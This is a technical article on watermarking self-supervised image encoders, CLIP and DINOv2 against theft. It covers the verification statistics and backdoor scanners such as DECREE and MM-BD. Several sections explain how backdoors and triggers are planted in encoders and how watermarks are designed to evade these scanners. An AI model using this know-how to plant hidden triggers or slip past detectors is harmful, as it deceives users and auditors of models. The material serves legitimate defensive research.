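$$\sum_i \lVert u_i - \bar{u} \rVert^2 = n - 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j$$

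Each dot product on the right is a cosine similarity, so raising the cosines lowers the variance by a proportional amount. The new loss is therefore the variance loss applied only to the vectors' directions. Ignoring their lengths may make training easier, but it doesn't by itself explain why the watermark should work on unfamiliar kinds of images.

The choice of training pictures affects whether the watermark carries over to new tasks. If the owner planted it using only CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, the encoder might learn to group triggered animals and vehicles but not triggered traffic signs. Lv and colleagues therefore add the trigger to a *multi-domain shadow dataset*, which contains pictures from several unrelated sources. Because the loss compares all pairs, it pulls a triggered sign towards a triggered dog as well as towards other signs. The encoder can do this consistently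 only by relying on the trigger and ignoring the rest of the picture. Lv and colleagues cite work on domain adaptation (the study of how models cope with new kinds of data) to support the idea that a feature that stays the same across several domains should carry over to others. This makes transfer plausible, but only tests on unseen tasks can confirm it.

Whether the downstream tasks were unseen depends on what the shadow dataset contained. The early version of the paper describes a set drawn mostly from CIFAR-10, with 100 pictures from ImageNet, 43 traffic signs (one of every kind in the downstream task) and 20 pictures from STL-10 (two per class). A real owner who didn't know the thief's task would not have these examples. The version presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024 uses 8,000 images. Lv and colleagues state in their conference slides that they leave out a dataset when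 it is also the downstream task, which makes for a fairer test of transfer.

### Entropy and the outlier index

Lv and colleagues reject using the fraction of triggered pictures that ends up in the most common class as the owner's test, even though clustered embeddings tend to share a label. The fraction expected by chance depends on the number of classes, which is 10 for CIFAR-10, 43 for the traffic signs and 1,000 for ImageNet, so no single threshold would suit all three.

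Their test measures how varied the labels are and compares triggered pictures with clean ones on the same classifier. The measure is Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes and $y_i$ is the share of pictures that the classifier assigns to class $i$. A class with no pictures contributes zero. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make the entropy negative.) Entropy is 0 when all pictures get the same label and highest when the labels are spread evenly.

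With ten classes, an even spread has an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. If 85% of the triggered pictures fall in one class and the remaining 15% are spread evenly over the other nine, the large class contributes $-0.85 \log_2 0.85 \approx 0.20$ bits. Each of the other classes has a share of one sixtieth, so together they contribute $0.15 \log_2 60 \approx 0.89$ bits. The total is about 1.09 bits, less than a third of the entropy of the even spread.

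Entropy also works when a cluster lies across the boundary between two regions. If half of the triggered pictures got one label and half got another, the most common class would hold only 50% of them, but the entropy would still be just 1 bit.

To decide whether a drop in entropy is unusual, the owner needs to know how much entropy varies without the trigger. Lv and colleagues used ten sets of clean pictures, each with 30 pictures per class, and calculated the entropy of each set's labels. They then did the same for pictures with the trigger. If $H_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the list of all eleven entropies and $H_{\mathrm{wm}}$ is the triggered one, the outlier index is

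$$\text{index} = \frac{\mathrm{median}(H_{\mathrm{all}}) - H_{\mathrm{wm}}}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

The *median absolute deviation* (MAD) is the median distance of the entropies in the list from their median. Unlike a standard deviation, it barely changes when one value is extreme, so the triggered set does not inflate the scale against which it is measured. For normally distributed values, 1.4826 times the MAD estimates the standard deviation. The index is then the number of standard deviations by which the triggered entropy falls below the median.

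The owner claims the classifier when the index is above 3. Lv and colleagues justify this threshold by noting that 99.7% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean. But that figure describes variation among one classifier's clean sets and doesn't measure how often the trigger disturbs an innocent classifier.

The index depends heavily on the scatter of the clean sets. In the ten-class example, the drop from 3.32 to 1.09 bits gives the following results for two assumed values of the MAD:

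$$\frac{3.32 - 1.09}{1.4826 \times 0.02} \approx 75 \qquad\qquad \frac{3.32 - 1.09}{1.4826 \times 0.1} \approx 15$$

One index is five times the other, even though the triggered labels are identical in both cases. The MAD also determines how strong the effect must be to pass. With a MAD of 0.02, an entropy drop of 0.09 bits is enough, which happens when about 22% of the triggered pictures fall in one class and the rest are spread evenly. With a MAD of 0.1, about 40% of the pictures would have to fall in that class.

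The owner also influences the scatter by choosing the set size, since entropy usually varies less between larger sets. A higher index therefore does not always mean a stronger watermark, and comparing values between tasks or papers is risky. With 43 classes, for example, an even spread has 5.43 bits of entropy, so the entropy can drop further than with ten classes. At 30 pictures per class, each set also contains 1,290 pictures instead of 300.

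### SSL-WM on four kinds of encoder

Lv and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and BiGAN. Unlike the contrastive methods, BiGAN trains the encoder together with an image generator. They then froze each encoder and trained classifiers on it for four tasks. The table gives the outlier index for each task, the range of accuracy changes across tasks, and the extra pretraining time.

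| Marked encoder | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | STL-10 | Traffic signs | Accuracy change (points) | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 99.4 | 37.5 | 22.2 | 53.4 | −1.0 to +0.2 | 78% |
| MoCo v2 | 28.0 | 27.3 | 99.4 | 54.0 | −2.5 to −0.4 | 42% |
| BYOL | 17.5 | 9.5 | 3.7 | 32.5 | +3.1 to +5.6 | 99% |
| BiGAN | 3.7 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 27.1 | −5.7 to −2.2 | 0.5% |

All 16 marked classifiers passed the threshold. The corresponding unmarked classifiers scored between −3.9 and 0.7, so none passed. Across all the encoders in the study, which also include CLIP and the language model BERT, the average index was 33.50 and the lowest was 3.67, for BYOL on STL-10.

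The index varied widely between methods. SimCLR and MoCo v2 averaged more than 50 on the four image tasks, BYOL about 16 and BiGAN about 13. BYOL on STL-10 and BiGAN on CIFAR-10 came close to failing. If the MAD was 0.02, an index of 3.67 corresponds to a drop of only 0.11 bits, which would be a weak effect on the labels. With a larger MAD, the same index would mean a stronger effect, so the index alone doesn't measure the effect's strength. In Lv and colleagues' plots of the BYOL embeddings, most triggered pictures formed a separate cluster but a few stayed among the clean ones, which partly explains BYOL's result.

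The table also lists a score of exactly 99.448 for both SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and MoCo v2 on STL-10. Different encoders and images are unlikely to produce identical scores, so one of the values may be a copying error. The remaining results for these two methods are well above 3 even if both entries are excluded.

The four tasks differ in difficulty. The encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-10, and CINIC-10 includes images from it. STL-10 has nearly the same classes but different photographs. Only the traffic signs are a completely different subject, and all four encoders scored at least 27 on them. This is encouraging for transfer, although the larger sets and greater number of classes probably also raised the scores.

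In a retest, Jiang and colleagues found that classifiers built on an SSL-WM encoder put more than 85% of triggered pictures in one class on every task tested. With a clean encoder, the most common class received 10% to 15% of them. This confirms the basic mechanism more directly than the index does. The index scores were 17.56 to 31.43 for marked encoders and 1.72 to 4.53 for clean ones, so at least one clean classifier exceeded the threshold.

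Lv and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.41 points, but BYOL's gains lower that average. The other three image encoders in the table lose about 1.8 points on average. Lv and colleagues suggest that the watermark loss adds noise that helps BYOL's training escape a poor solution. A simpler possibility is that their unmarked BYOL encoder was poorly trained, in which case the gain comes from a weak baseline and not from the watermark. Jiang and colleagues also pretrained a clean ResNet-18 with BYOL on CIFAR-10, and on all four tasks its accuracy was closer to that of Lv's marked encoder than to that of Lv's unmarked one. On CINIC-10, for instance, Jiang's clean encoder reached 70.1%, compared with 69.9% for Lv's marked encoder and 64.3% for the unmarked one.

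The extra training time also varies widely. Adding the watermark lengthened SimCLR's pretraining from 603 to 1,072 minutes and BYOL's from 919 to 1,833. BiGAN, which already took 6,700 minutes, needed only 32 more. The average increase across six encoders was about 332 minutes, though Lv and colleagues give it as 1,991, which is the sum. Much of the extra time probably comes from running the ordinary pretraining loss alongside the watermark loss. Jiang and colleagues also criticise this choice because the random blurring and other alterations that self-supervised training applies to images can distort the trigger.

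### What the owner needs from the suspect service

Both watermarks, like AWEncoder's label test, work with a service that returns nothing but a label, whereas *ArmSSL* needs confidences.

| Test | Output the owner needs | Pictures the owner sends | Evidence of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes | Top label | Pictures for the classifier's task, with and without the trigger | The trigger changes many labels |
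| SSL-WM | Top label | Ten clean sets with 30 pictures per class, and triggered pictures | The trigger makes the labels much less varied |
| AWEncoder | Top label | 1,000 pictures for the task, with and without the perturbation | The perturbation changes few labels |
| ArmSSL | Confidence in every class | About 200 of the owner's own pretraining pictures, with and without the trigger | The trigger shifts the confidences |

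SSL-WM sends the most queries. Its clean sets contain 3,000 pictures for a ten-class task and 12,900 for the traffic-sign task, not counting the triggered pictures. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, this took less than five seconds on average. On a commercial service, the owner would have to pay for the queries, and such a large batch might attract the thief's attention.

All three label-only tests, including AWEncoder's, require the owner to know the classifier's task by the time of verification. The owner can usually find this out easily, because a company selling a classifier advertises what it does. Finding suitable pictures can be harder. Anyone can photograph traffic signs, but the owner may be unable to get images of 30 tissue samples for each of a dozen diagnoses.

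Jiang and colleagues object that counting label changes is less reliable when the pictures don't suit the classifier's task. A house-number classifier given photographs of animals might answer "1" with or without the trigger, so few labels would change even if the encoder were stolen. SSL-WM has a similar weakness. If the classifier gave nearly all the clean photographs the same digit, the entropy of those labels would already be close to zero, and the trigger could not lower it much further. Lv and colleagues add that a service might reject such pictures as irrelevant.

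Confidence scores can shift before the top label does, so they reduce this problem and provide more information per query. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 20 pairs of images were enough to detect the watermark on all four tasks. But the thief decides what the service returns and can hide the scores without affecting customers who only want the label.

The thief sells the classifier's labels and so cannot hide them, but can make some of them wrong. Lv and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the classifier's confidences before it chose a label. Accuracy dropped sharply on all four tasks, with reported figures of 46.2% for CIFAR-10 and 13.7% for traffic signs. SSL-WM still passed on every task, with indices between 7.8 and 26.2.

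## How the trigger can be found, and watermarks built to avoid it

Adding noise to every answer spoils the thief's product for ordinary customers. A thief who knew the trigger could instead refuse only the owner's queries, or retrain the encoder until it ignores the trigger. A thief who learned only that the encoder was watermarked could still steal a different one or try to remove the watermark.

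SSL-WM and SSLGuard both give all triggered images nearly the same embedding, which makes the watermark possible to detect. The owner tests for this clustering, but anyone with the encoder's weights can also look for it without knowing the trigger.

### A cluster that does not belong

In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) measured how tight such a cluster is. They calculated the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 pictures, using one clean encoder and one with a malicious backdoor.

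| Encoder | Pictures without the trigger | Pictures with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The two encoders are hard to tell apart on ordinary pictures. Adding the trigger makes the pictures' embeddings slightly more similar even on the clean encoder, probably because all the pictures then share a patch. On the backdoored encoder, it makes the embeddings of a ship, a frog and a truck almost identical.

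Jiang and colleagues found a cosine of 0.99 for SSLGuard, and the same figure holds for SSL-WM. In Lv and colleagues' plots of an SSL-WM encoder, the triggered pictures form their own cluster on all four downstream tasks. This separation from the ordinary pictures makes the cluster conspicuous, though Lv and colleagues present it as a strength because it limits the watermark's harm to accuracy.

### DECREE searches the encoder

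Feng and colleagues built a scanner, DECREE, that looks for the smallest pattern able to bring pictures together. It stamps a candidate pattern $t$ on pictures in the same way as SSLGuard, except that each value in the mask $a$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. DECREE then adjusts $a$ and $t$ by gradient descent to solve

$$\min \lVert a \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{p=1}^{N} \sum_{q=1}^{N} \cos\big(E(x'_p), E(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

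where $E$ is the encoder, $x'_p$ is the $p$-th of the $N$ stamped pictures in a batch and $\lVert a \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. (Feng and colleagues define their mask as the share of each pixel that stays, and then minimise it, which would make the pattern as large as possible. The reimplementation in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of a newer attack, minimises the share that the pattern replaces, as here.)

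Every encoder has some pattern that satisfies the condition, because a pattern that covers the whole picture makes all the inputs identical. DECREE therefore divides the size of the pattern it found by the largest possible size and reports a backdoor if the ratio is below 0.1.

The pattern DECREE finds is usually smaller than the real trigger. A white square of 10 by 10 pixels covers 9.8% of a CIFAR-10 picture, but the pattern DECREE found for it covered only 3.7%. For the largest square that Feng and colleagues tried, which covered 19.1%, the pattern covered 4.9%. Apparently the encoder learns to react to part of the trigger.

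The search takes 15 to 20 seconds and needs no labels. Feng and colleagues normally used 1,000 pictures, but 50 gave almost the same ratio, and pictures from a different dataset also worked. The search calculates gradients, so it requires the encoder's weights, which a thief with a direct copy has but a customer of an embedding service does not.

Feng and colleagues tried DECREE on 444 encoders. It caught 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. The test favoured DECREE because it included only backdoored encoders whose backdoors worked well. DECREE missed one attack that rarely succeeded and another that spread its trigger over the whole picture, both with ratios of about 0.23. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes an attack on large encoders that gave ratios of 0.220 on CLIP and 0.498 on EVA, so DECREE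 passed both as clean. DECREE caught the older BadEncoder attack on both encoders. A low ratio is thus good evidence of a planted cluster, but an encoder with a high ratio may still be backdoored.

### MM-BD searches the classifier

A thief who has already built a classifier can scan that instead. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, proposed a method that makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like. It uses the scores $g_c(x)$ that a classifier gives each class $c$ before converting them to confidences. For every class, it looks for the input that makes this class beat its closest rival by the widest margin:

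$$r_c = \max_{x} \Big[ g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x) \Big]$$

Here $x$ can be any image, including a meaningless one. The search starts from 30 images of random noise and follows the gradient, so it needs no real images.

In a backdoored classifier, one class tends to have a much larger maximum margin than the others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Ordinary training pictures vary, as photographs of birds do in species, angle and light, but the trigger looks the same in every poisoned picture, so the network learns to react very strongly to the trigger.

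They illustrate the effect with a linear classifier, which scores class $c$ as $w_c \cdot x$. Suppose it gets every training picture right by a margin of at least $\tau$. Take a picture $x$ from class $s$, and a trigger $v$ that the attacker adds to it to obtain the label $t$. Both the clean and the poisoned picture satisfy the margin:

$$(w_s - w_t) \cdot x \geq \tau \qquad\qquad (w_t - w_s) \cdot (x + v) \geq \tau$$

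Adding the two inequalities gives $(w_t - w_s) \cdot v \geq 2\tau$, so the trigger alone favours $t$ over $s$ by at least twice the margin guaranteed for an ordinary picture. This makes the effect plausible but doesn't prove it, because the argument compares guaranteed minimums, whereas MM-BD measures maximums, and because real networks are not linear.

To decide whether the largest margin is abnormal, MM-BD fits a gamma distribution $H_0$ to the margins of all the other classes and calculates

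$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. It reports a backdoor if $p$ is below 0.05. With ten classes, the largest margin has to fall in the top 0.57% of the distribution fitted to the other nine.

The overfitting argument does not apply directly to a classifier built on a watermarked encoder, because the thief trains the classifier only on clean pictures. Any abnormal margin must therefore come from the encoder, probably because the planted cluster lies deep inside one class's region and an input that reaches the cluster gets an extreme score. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, an STL-10 classifier had a $p$-value of 0.028 on an SSL-WM encoder and 0.113 on a clean one.

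### Two opposite verdicts on SSL-WM

In 2024, Lv and colleagues reported that none of the detectors they tried detected SSL-WM. They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers built on four watermarked encoders, trained with SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and BiGAN.

| Detector | What it looks for | Result on the four marked encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small pattern that sends pictures to one class | Alarms for three, but the patterns had no overlap with the trigger |
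| ABS | A few neurons that can force a class | Alarms for two, but the patterns barely overlapped the trigger |
| MNTD | Traits of backdoored models, learned from examples | No alarms |
| Beatrix | Single inputs with unusual activations | Caught at most 0.4% of triggered pictures |

In 2026, Jiang and colleagues ran DECREE on 64 clean encoders, 64 marked with SSL-WM, and 64 marked with SSLGuard. It flagged every watermarked encoder, with one false alarm among the clean ones in each comparison, and the patterns it found closely resembled the real triggers. MM-BD flagged all 64 SSL-WM classifiers on each of four tasks and none of the clean ones.

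The SSLGuard result is more surprising because its original trigger covers 35% of the image, far above DECREE's limit of 10%. If Jiang and colleagues kept that size, a fraction of the trigger must be enough to set off the watermark.

The two sets of results are compatible, mainly because Lv and colleagues used detectors designed for ordinary classifiers. Feng and colleagues had already shown that these detectors can perform badly on encoders. They planted a backdoor that moved triggered pictures towards a photograph of the digit 1, and then built three classifiers on the encoder. Neural Cleanse and ABS both flagged the classifier for house numbers, where "1" is a class. Neither flagged the classifiers for STL-10 and traffic signs, which used the same encoder but have no such class.

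SSL-WM has no target class. Lv and colleagues suggest that Neural Cleanse misses the watermark because it searches for inputs that the model assigns to a class with high confidence, while the watermark's cluster lies apart from all the classes. They attribute MNTD's failure to its training examples, which were backdoored models trained with labels. They did not try DECREE, which appeared in March 2023.

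This explanation is incomplete, because MM-BD also scans classifiers for extreme scores, yet it succeeded. The difference may be that MM-BD can search over whole images instead of small patterns on real pictures.

The two groups also counted success differently. Lv and colleagues counted an alarm as a failure if the detector recovered the wrong trigger, which is reasonable when the goal is to remove the watermark. When they used Neural Cleanse's patterns to retrain or prune the classifiers, SSL-WM's own test still detected the watermark, with an outlier index of at least 4.5. But a thief who only wanted to know whether the encoder carried a watermark could have learned this from Neural Cleanse three times out of four. How informative those alarms are depends on how often the tool also flags unmarked classifiers, which Lv and colleagues do not report.

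### ArmSSL scatters the triggered pictures

Feng and colleagues tried to evade their own scanner, DECREE, by penalising similarity between the embeddings of triggered pictures during the attacker's training. With a strong enough penalty, the ratio rose from 0.056 to 0.14 and DECREE classified the encoder as clean. However, the share of triggered pictures that received the attacker's chosen label fell from 99.7% to 69.9%.

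An attacker accepts this drawback because the attack needs every triggered picture to get the same label. A watermark only has to cause a change that the owner can test for, so the encoder can map triggered pictures to many different parts of its feature space. Jiang and colleagues' watermark, ArmSSL, takes advantage of this.

The owner starts with a pretrained encoder and some of its unlabelled pretraining pictures. The owner groups the pictures' embeddings with a clustering algorithm such as k-means and picks one group at random as the *source cluster*. The owner takes 200 representative pictures from it, or 500 for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, and makes a triggered copy of each. A picture and its copy form a *probing pair*. The owner also records the embeddings of central pictures, one from each of several other clusters, to use as *anchors*.

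The loss that plants the watermark is

$$L_{\mathrm{wm}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \big| \cos\big(E(x_i), E(x'_i)\big) \big|$$

where $S$ is the number of probing pairs, $x_i$ is the clean picture in a pair and $x'_i$ its triggered copy. The loss is smallest when the two embeddings are perpendicular. Wu and colleagues' watermark also pushed triggered pictures away from their clean versions, but left open where they should go. ArmSSL assigns each triggered picture to an anchor:

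$$L_{\mathrm{ent}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \Big( 1 - \cos\big(E(x'_i), a_i\big) \Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the anchor for pair $i$. If the source cluster contained dogs, the trigger would move some dog images towards ships, others towards birds, and so on.

Using several anchors helps against DECREE, which looks for patterns that bring the average cosine between triggered embeddings above 0.99. Suppose the owner divides the pairs evenly among nine anchors, with a cosine of 0.2 between any two. Even if every triggered picture's embedding matched its anchor exactly, the average would be only about $\frac{1}{9} + \frac{8}{9} \times 0.2 \approx 0.29$.

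With this loss alone, the owner might simply exchange one tight cluster for nine smaller ones. ArmSSL therefore also minimises the *sliced Wasserstein distance* between the triggered and the clean embeddings, which measures how differently the two sets are spread out. It chooses $J$ random directions, projects every embedding onto each of them to get a single number, and sorts the numbers. For two sets of $n$ embeddings, the squared distance is

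$$\frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} (p_{jk} - q_{jk})^2$$

where $p_{jk}$ is the $k$-th smallest number for the clean embeddings in direction $j$, and $q_{jk}$ is the same for the triggered ones. Suppose that in one direction the clean embeddings give 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the triggered ones all give 2.5. The averages match, but this direction still contributes $(2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25)/4 = 1.25$. The distance thus penalises a tight cluster even when it sits in the middle of the ordinary pictures.

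The last part is a reference loss that keeps the embeddings of clean pictures close to those of the original encoder. It is the same as SSLGuard's embedding-match loss, apart from a constant.

These aims partly conflict. If an anchor has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the source cluster, a triggered picture's embedding cannot both match the anchor and be perpendicular to the embedding of its clean version. Jiang and colleagues train with only the watermark and reference losses at first, then add the two scattering losses after some epochs. None of the losses applies to triggered pictures from other clusters, so the owner verifies with pictures from the source cluster.

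### One test for embeddings and one for confidences

To check a suspect, the owner sends both pictures of each probing pair and reduces the two answers to one number, $d_i$. With embedding access, this is 1 minus the absolute cosine between the embeddings. With a downstream classifier, it is the L1 distance between the two lists of confidences, which means the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. (The paper's formal hypothesis compares the two lists with a "greater than" sign, which is not well defined for lists. The distance comes from the accompanying text.)

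In both cases, a paired t-test then checks whether the average shift $\bar{d}$ exceeds an allowance $\tau$:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \tau}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the shifts and $n$ the number of pairs. The allowance exists because a trigger slightly disturbs any model. For classifiers it is 0.15, or 0.2 if the encoder was pretrained on ImageNet. The owner claims the model if the $p$-value is at most 0.05.

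The resulting $p$-values are easy to misread. With 200 pairs, an average shift of 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.1 and an allowance of 0.15, $t$ is about −14 and the $p$-value is practically 1, which means only that the average shift was below the allowance. Very small $p$-values partly reflect the number of queries. For a CIFAR-10 classifier on one marked encoder, increasing the number of pairs from 20 to 200 lowered the $p$-value from 0.018 to $4.5 \times 10^{-17}$, with the same watermark.

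The classifier test requires confidence scores, so it does not work as published on a service that returns only labels. An owner could treat each label as a confidence of 1, but the test would then just count label changes, as Wu and colleagues' test does.

Jiang and colleagues tested classifiers on 42 combinations of training method, pretraining data and downstream task. The highest $p$-value for a marked encoder was $7 \times 10^{-17}$. Clean encoders mostly had $p$-values close to 1, with one at 0.89. In tests with access to the embeddings, three marked encoders all had $p$-values below $10^{-38}$. The paper also reports successful verification after fine-tuning and moderate pruning, and no false accusations against independent encoders.

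For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, the watermark reduced downstream accuracy by an average of 0.25 to 0.61 points, depending on the training method. With ImageNet the average drop was 1.13 points, and the largest drop was 3.2 points, for a BYOL encoder pretrained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One SimCLR encoder gained 12.6 points on house numbers after watermarking. A watermark is unlikely to cause such an improvement, so the clean baseline was probably poor. Embedding the watermark took 4% to 8% of the total training time, whereas SSL-WM increased training time by 78% for SimCLR.

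### ArmSSL against the scanners

DECREE flagged 8 of 64 ArmSSL encoders and 2 of 64 clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. MM-BD flagged none of the 64 ArmSSL classifiers for CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10, one for STL-10 and four for Imagenette. Jiang and colleagues describe its accuracy of 50% to 53% as close to random guessing, but MM-BD called nearly every classifier clean. That is better for the owner than random guessing, because a thief who ran MM-BD would see no reason for suspicion.

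Jiang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, including the tests of the two rival watermarks, and they designed ArmSSL with these scanners in mind. DECREE searches for a pattern that makes embeddings alike, but ArmSSL's training makes the triggered embeddings differ, so ArmSSL could be expected to do well against it.

A scanner designed to look for ArmSSL's own behaviour would be a harder test. For example, a thief could cluster some pictures and search for a small pattern that, when added to the pictures in a cluster, makes their embeddings perpendicular to the clean ones. Small patterns can disturb clean encoders too, so this would reveal the watermark only if the patterns needed for ArmSSL encoders were noticeably smaller than those needed for clean ones. Jiang and colleagues tested attackers who already knew the trigger, the probing pictures or both, but did not test one who searched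 for the trigger this way.

### Filtering the owner's queries

A thief who cannot find the trigger in advance can still inspect each incoming picture. *Februus* (2019) introduced a method for cleaning pictures before they reach a classifier. The method locates the region that most influences the classifier's answer, removes it and fills the gap with generated content. This reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks on classifiers from 100% to nearly 0%.

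Lv and colleagues tried Februus on SSL-WM, and the watermark survived. On CIFAR-10, the outlier index fell from 76.6 to 41.8 for SimCLR and from 9.7 to 4.7 for BiGAN, but both stayed above the threshold of 3. Februus also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 8 to 10 points for the three contrastive encoders, which the thief's customers would have noticed. Lv and colleagues think Februus often removed the wrong region and did not always restore the picture well.

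They also tested the local outlier factor, a standard outlier detector, which caught an average of 1.4% of triggered pictures. It flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours. Triggered pictures cluster together, so it misses most of them.

The opposite check, looking for pictures that differ in content but have almost the same embedding, should work better. Lv and colleagues anticipate something like this and advise owners to hide a few triggered pictures among many clean ones and to use several accounts. That would keep the average similarity of the queries low, but it would not stop a thief who stored every embedding and compared each new one with all the others. ArmSSL avoids this check but has a similar weakness, because its owner sends every picture twice, with and without the trigger. A service could detect near-duplicates and return the same answer to both.

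A more recent filter, described in *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), compares the suspect encoder with trusted ones. It relies on the tendency of large, separately trained encoders to agree on which pictures are similar. Each picture goes through the suspect encoder and two trusted public ones, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. A small network then scores how well the suspect's embedding fits the other two. This network is trained only on clean pictures, to distinguish embeddings of the same picture from embeddings of different ones. A second network can replace a suspicious embedding with one that fits.

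The replacement reduced the average success rate of seven backdoor attacks on a self-supervised encoder from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. The success rate of two attacks on CLIP fell to zero. Chen and colleagues tested malicious backdoors and adversarial perturbations, but not ownership watermarks.

The filter should still worry owners, because it does not need triggered images to form a cluster. ArmSSL hides a triggered dog among the encoder's other embeddings by making its embedding look like that of an ordinary ship. DINOv2 would still place the picture among dogs, and the filter is designed to detect this kind of disagreement between encoders. AWEncoder might escape detection if its perturbation does not disturb the two trusted encoders, because its marked encoder gives a perturbed picture nearly its normal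 embedding.

The filter also requires the thief to run every customer's picture through DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 as well as the stolen encoder. Anyone able to do that already has two strong encoders without stealing one.

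## Watermarks for CLIP and large vision transformers

Most of the experiments so far used small ResNets, which a laboratory can train in a day or two. CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 cost far more to train, which restricts what the owner can do. CLIP's text encoder adds further restrictions.

SSL-WM normally adds its loss during pretraining. For CLIP, that would mean repeating a costly training run, so the owner will want to add the watermark to the finished model instead.

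The text encoder matters because CLIP uses it for *zero-shot* classification, which labels an image with the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's. The phrase embeddings act as the weights of a single-layer classifier that needs no training. If a watermark shifts all the image embeddings, a classifier trained on the shifted embeddings can adapt. The phrase embeddings stay fixed, so the same shift can ruin zero-shot classification.

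Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarking Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Multi-modal Embedding as a Service*, measured the damage from applying EmbMarker, a watermark for text-embedding services, to CLIP's text embeddings but not its image embeddings. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.4% to 62.6%. On MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, the share of images with a correct caption among the five best matches fell from 91.1% to 47.9%.

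CLIP's text encoder also lets the owner choose the label that triggered pictures will get, which is not possible with an ordinary encoder. The owner can calculate the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a banana" and train the image encoder to map triggered pictures to it. Any zero-shot classifier with a banana class should then label those pictures "banana".

### Ordinary backdoors on CLIP and DINOv2

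Lv and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's released CLIP model, which had a ResNet-50 image encoder, using SSL-WM's loss, which pulls the encoder's representations of triggered images together. This took 318 minutes on two GPUs. They then trained classifiers on the frozen encoder and, in a further test, fine-tuned the encoder and classifier together. They count an outlier index above 3 as proof that a model was copied.

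| Task | Accuracy before and after marking | Index, frozen encoder | Accuracy after full fine-tuning | Index after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7%, 70.2% | 4.22 | 86.0% | 31.86 |
| STL-10 | 94.6%, 92.6% | 57.07 | 81.8% | 21.51 |
| Traffic signs | 29.8%, 26.5% | 5.94 | 93.1% | 100.71 |

All six marked classifiers passed, and the unmarked ones with a frozen encoder scored at most 0.14. Two of the marked classifiers with a frozen encoder passed only narrowly, and the traffic-sign classifier performed poorly even without a watermark.

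After full fine-tuning, the index rose on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, probably because the classifiers became more accurate rather than because the watermark became stronger. Each clean set contains the same number of pictures from every class, so a perfect classifier would return the same even spread of labels for every set, and the entropy would not vary. The index divides by that variation, so it rises with accuracy even if the trigger's effect stays the same. The results on STL-10 fit this explanation, since accuracy and the index both fell. An accurate classifier built on an unmarked encoder might also pass the watermark test more easily, but Lv and colleagues report no index for an unmarked CLIP encoder after full fine-tuning.

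CLIP was tested only through trained classifiers, so we don't know whether the marked encoder still matches images with captions. SSL-WM's test should in principle also work on a zero-shot classifier, because images with the trigger cluster tightly and so will usually be closest to the same phrase.

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about attacks, but it includes a watermark test on CLIP with a ResNet-50. To link triggered pictures to a phrase, they trained the model on image–caption pairs, 0.3% of which had a pattern like a QR code in the picture and a mention of a banana in the caption. The owner stores the average embedding of the triggered pictures and later measures how close other embeddings are to it, which requires access to embeddings.

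The test recognised 98.5% of triggered pictures at a threshold that at most one in 10,000 clean pictures sent to the marked model would pass. After a round of fine-tuning designed to remove backdoors, it still recognised 97.1%. With 0.2% of pairs marked instead of 0.3%, these figures were 90.3% and 82.3%. The one-in-10,000 rate does not measure the risk of wrongly flagging an independent encoder, which may have its own response to the QR pattern.

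A customer can also adapt CLIP with a *soft prompt*, a few trained vectors that replace the words around a class name. Both encoders stay frozen, so a watermark in the image encoder would remain intact. Watermarking the soft prompt itself is harder because, according to *SWAP* (2025), backdoor watermarks designed for CLIP fail when the owner can train only the prompt.

DINOv2 has no text encoder, so a watermark for it does not have to account for captions. It is a *vision transformer*, a network that cuts a picture into small patches, turns each patch into a vector and updates the vectors together through a long series of blocks. Jiang and colleagues tested ArmSSL, which moves the embeddings of triggered pictures to many different places, on an encoder trained with the DINOv2 method. The watermark test gave a $p$-value of $2.1 \times 10^{-32}$ from embeddings and $3.1 \times 10^{-25}$ from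 a classifier's confidences, against a threshold of 0.05. After full fine-tuning, the $p$-value was $9.6 \times 10^{-18}$. The watermark also survived the removal of 60% of the weights.

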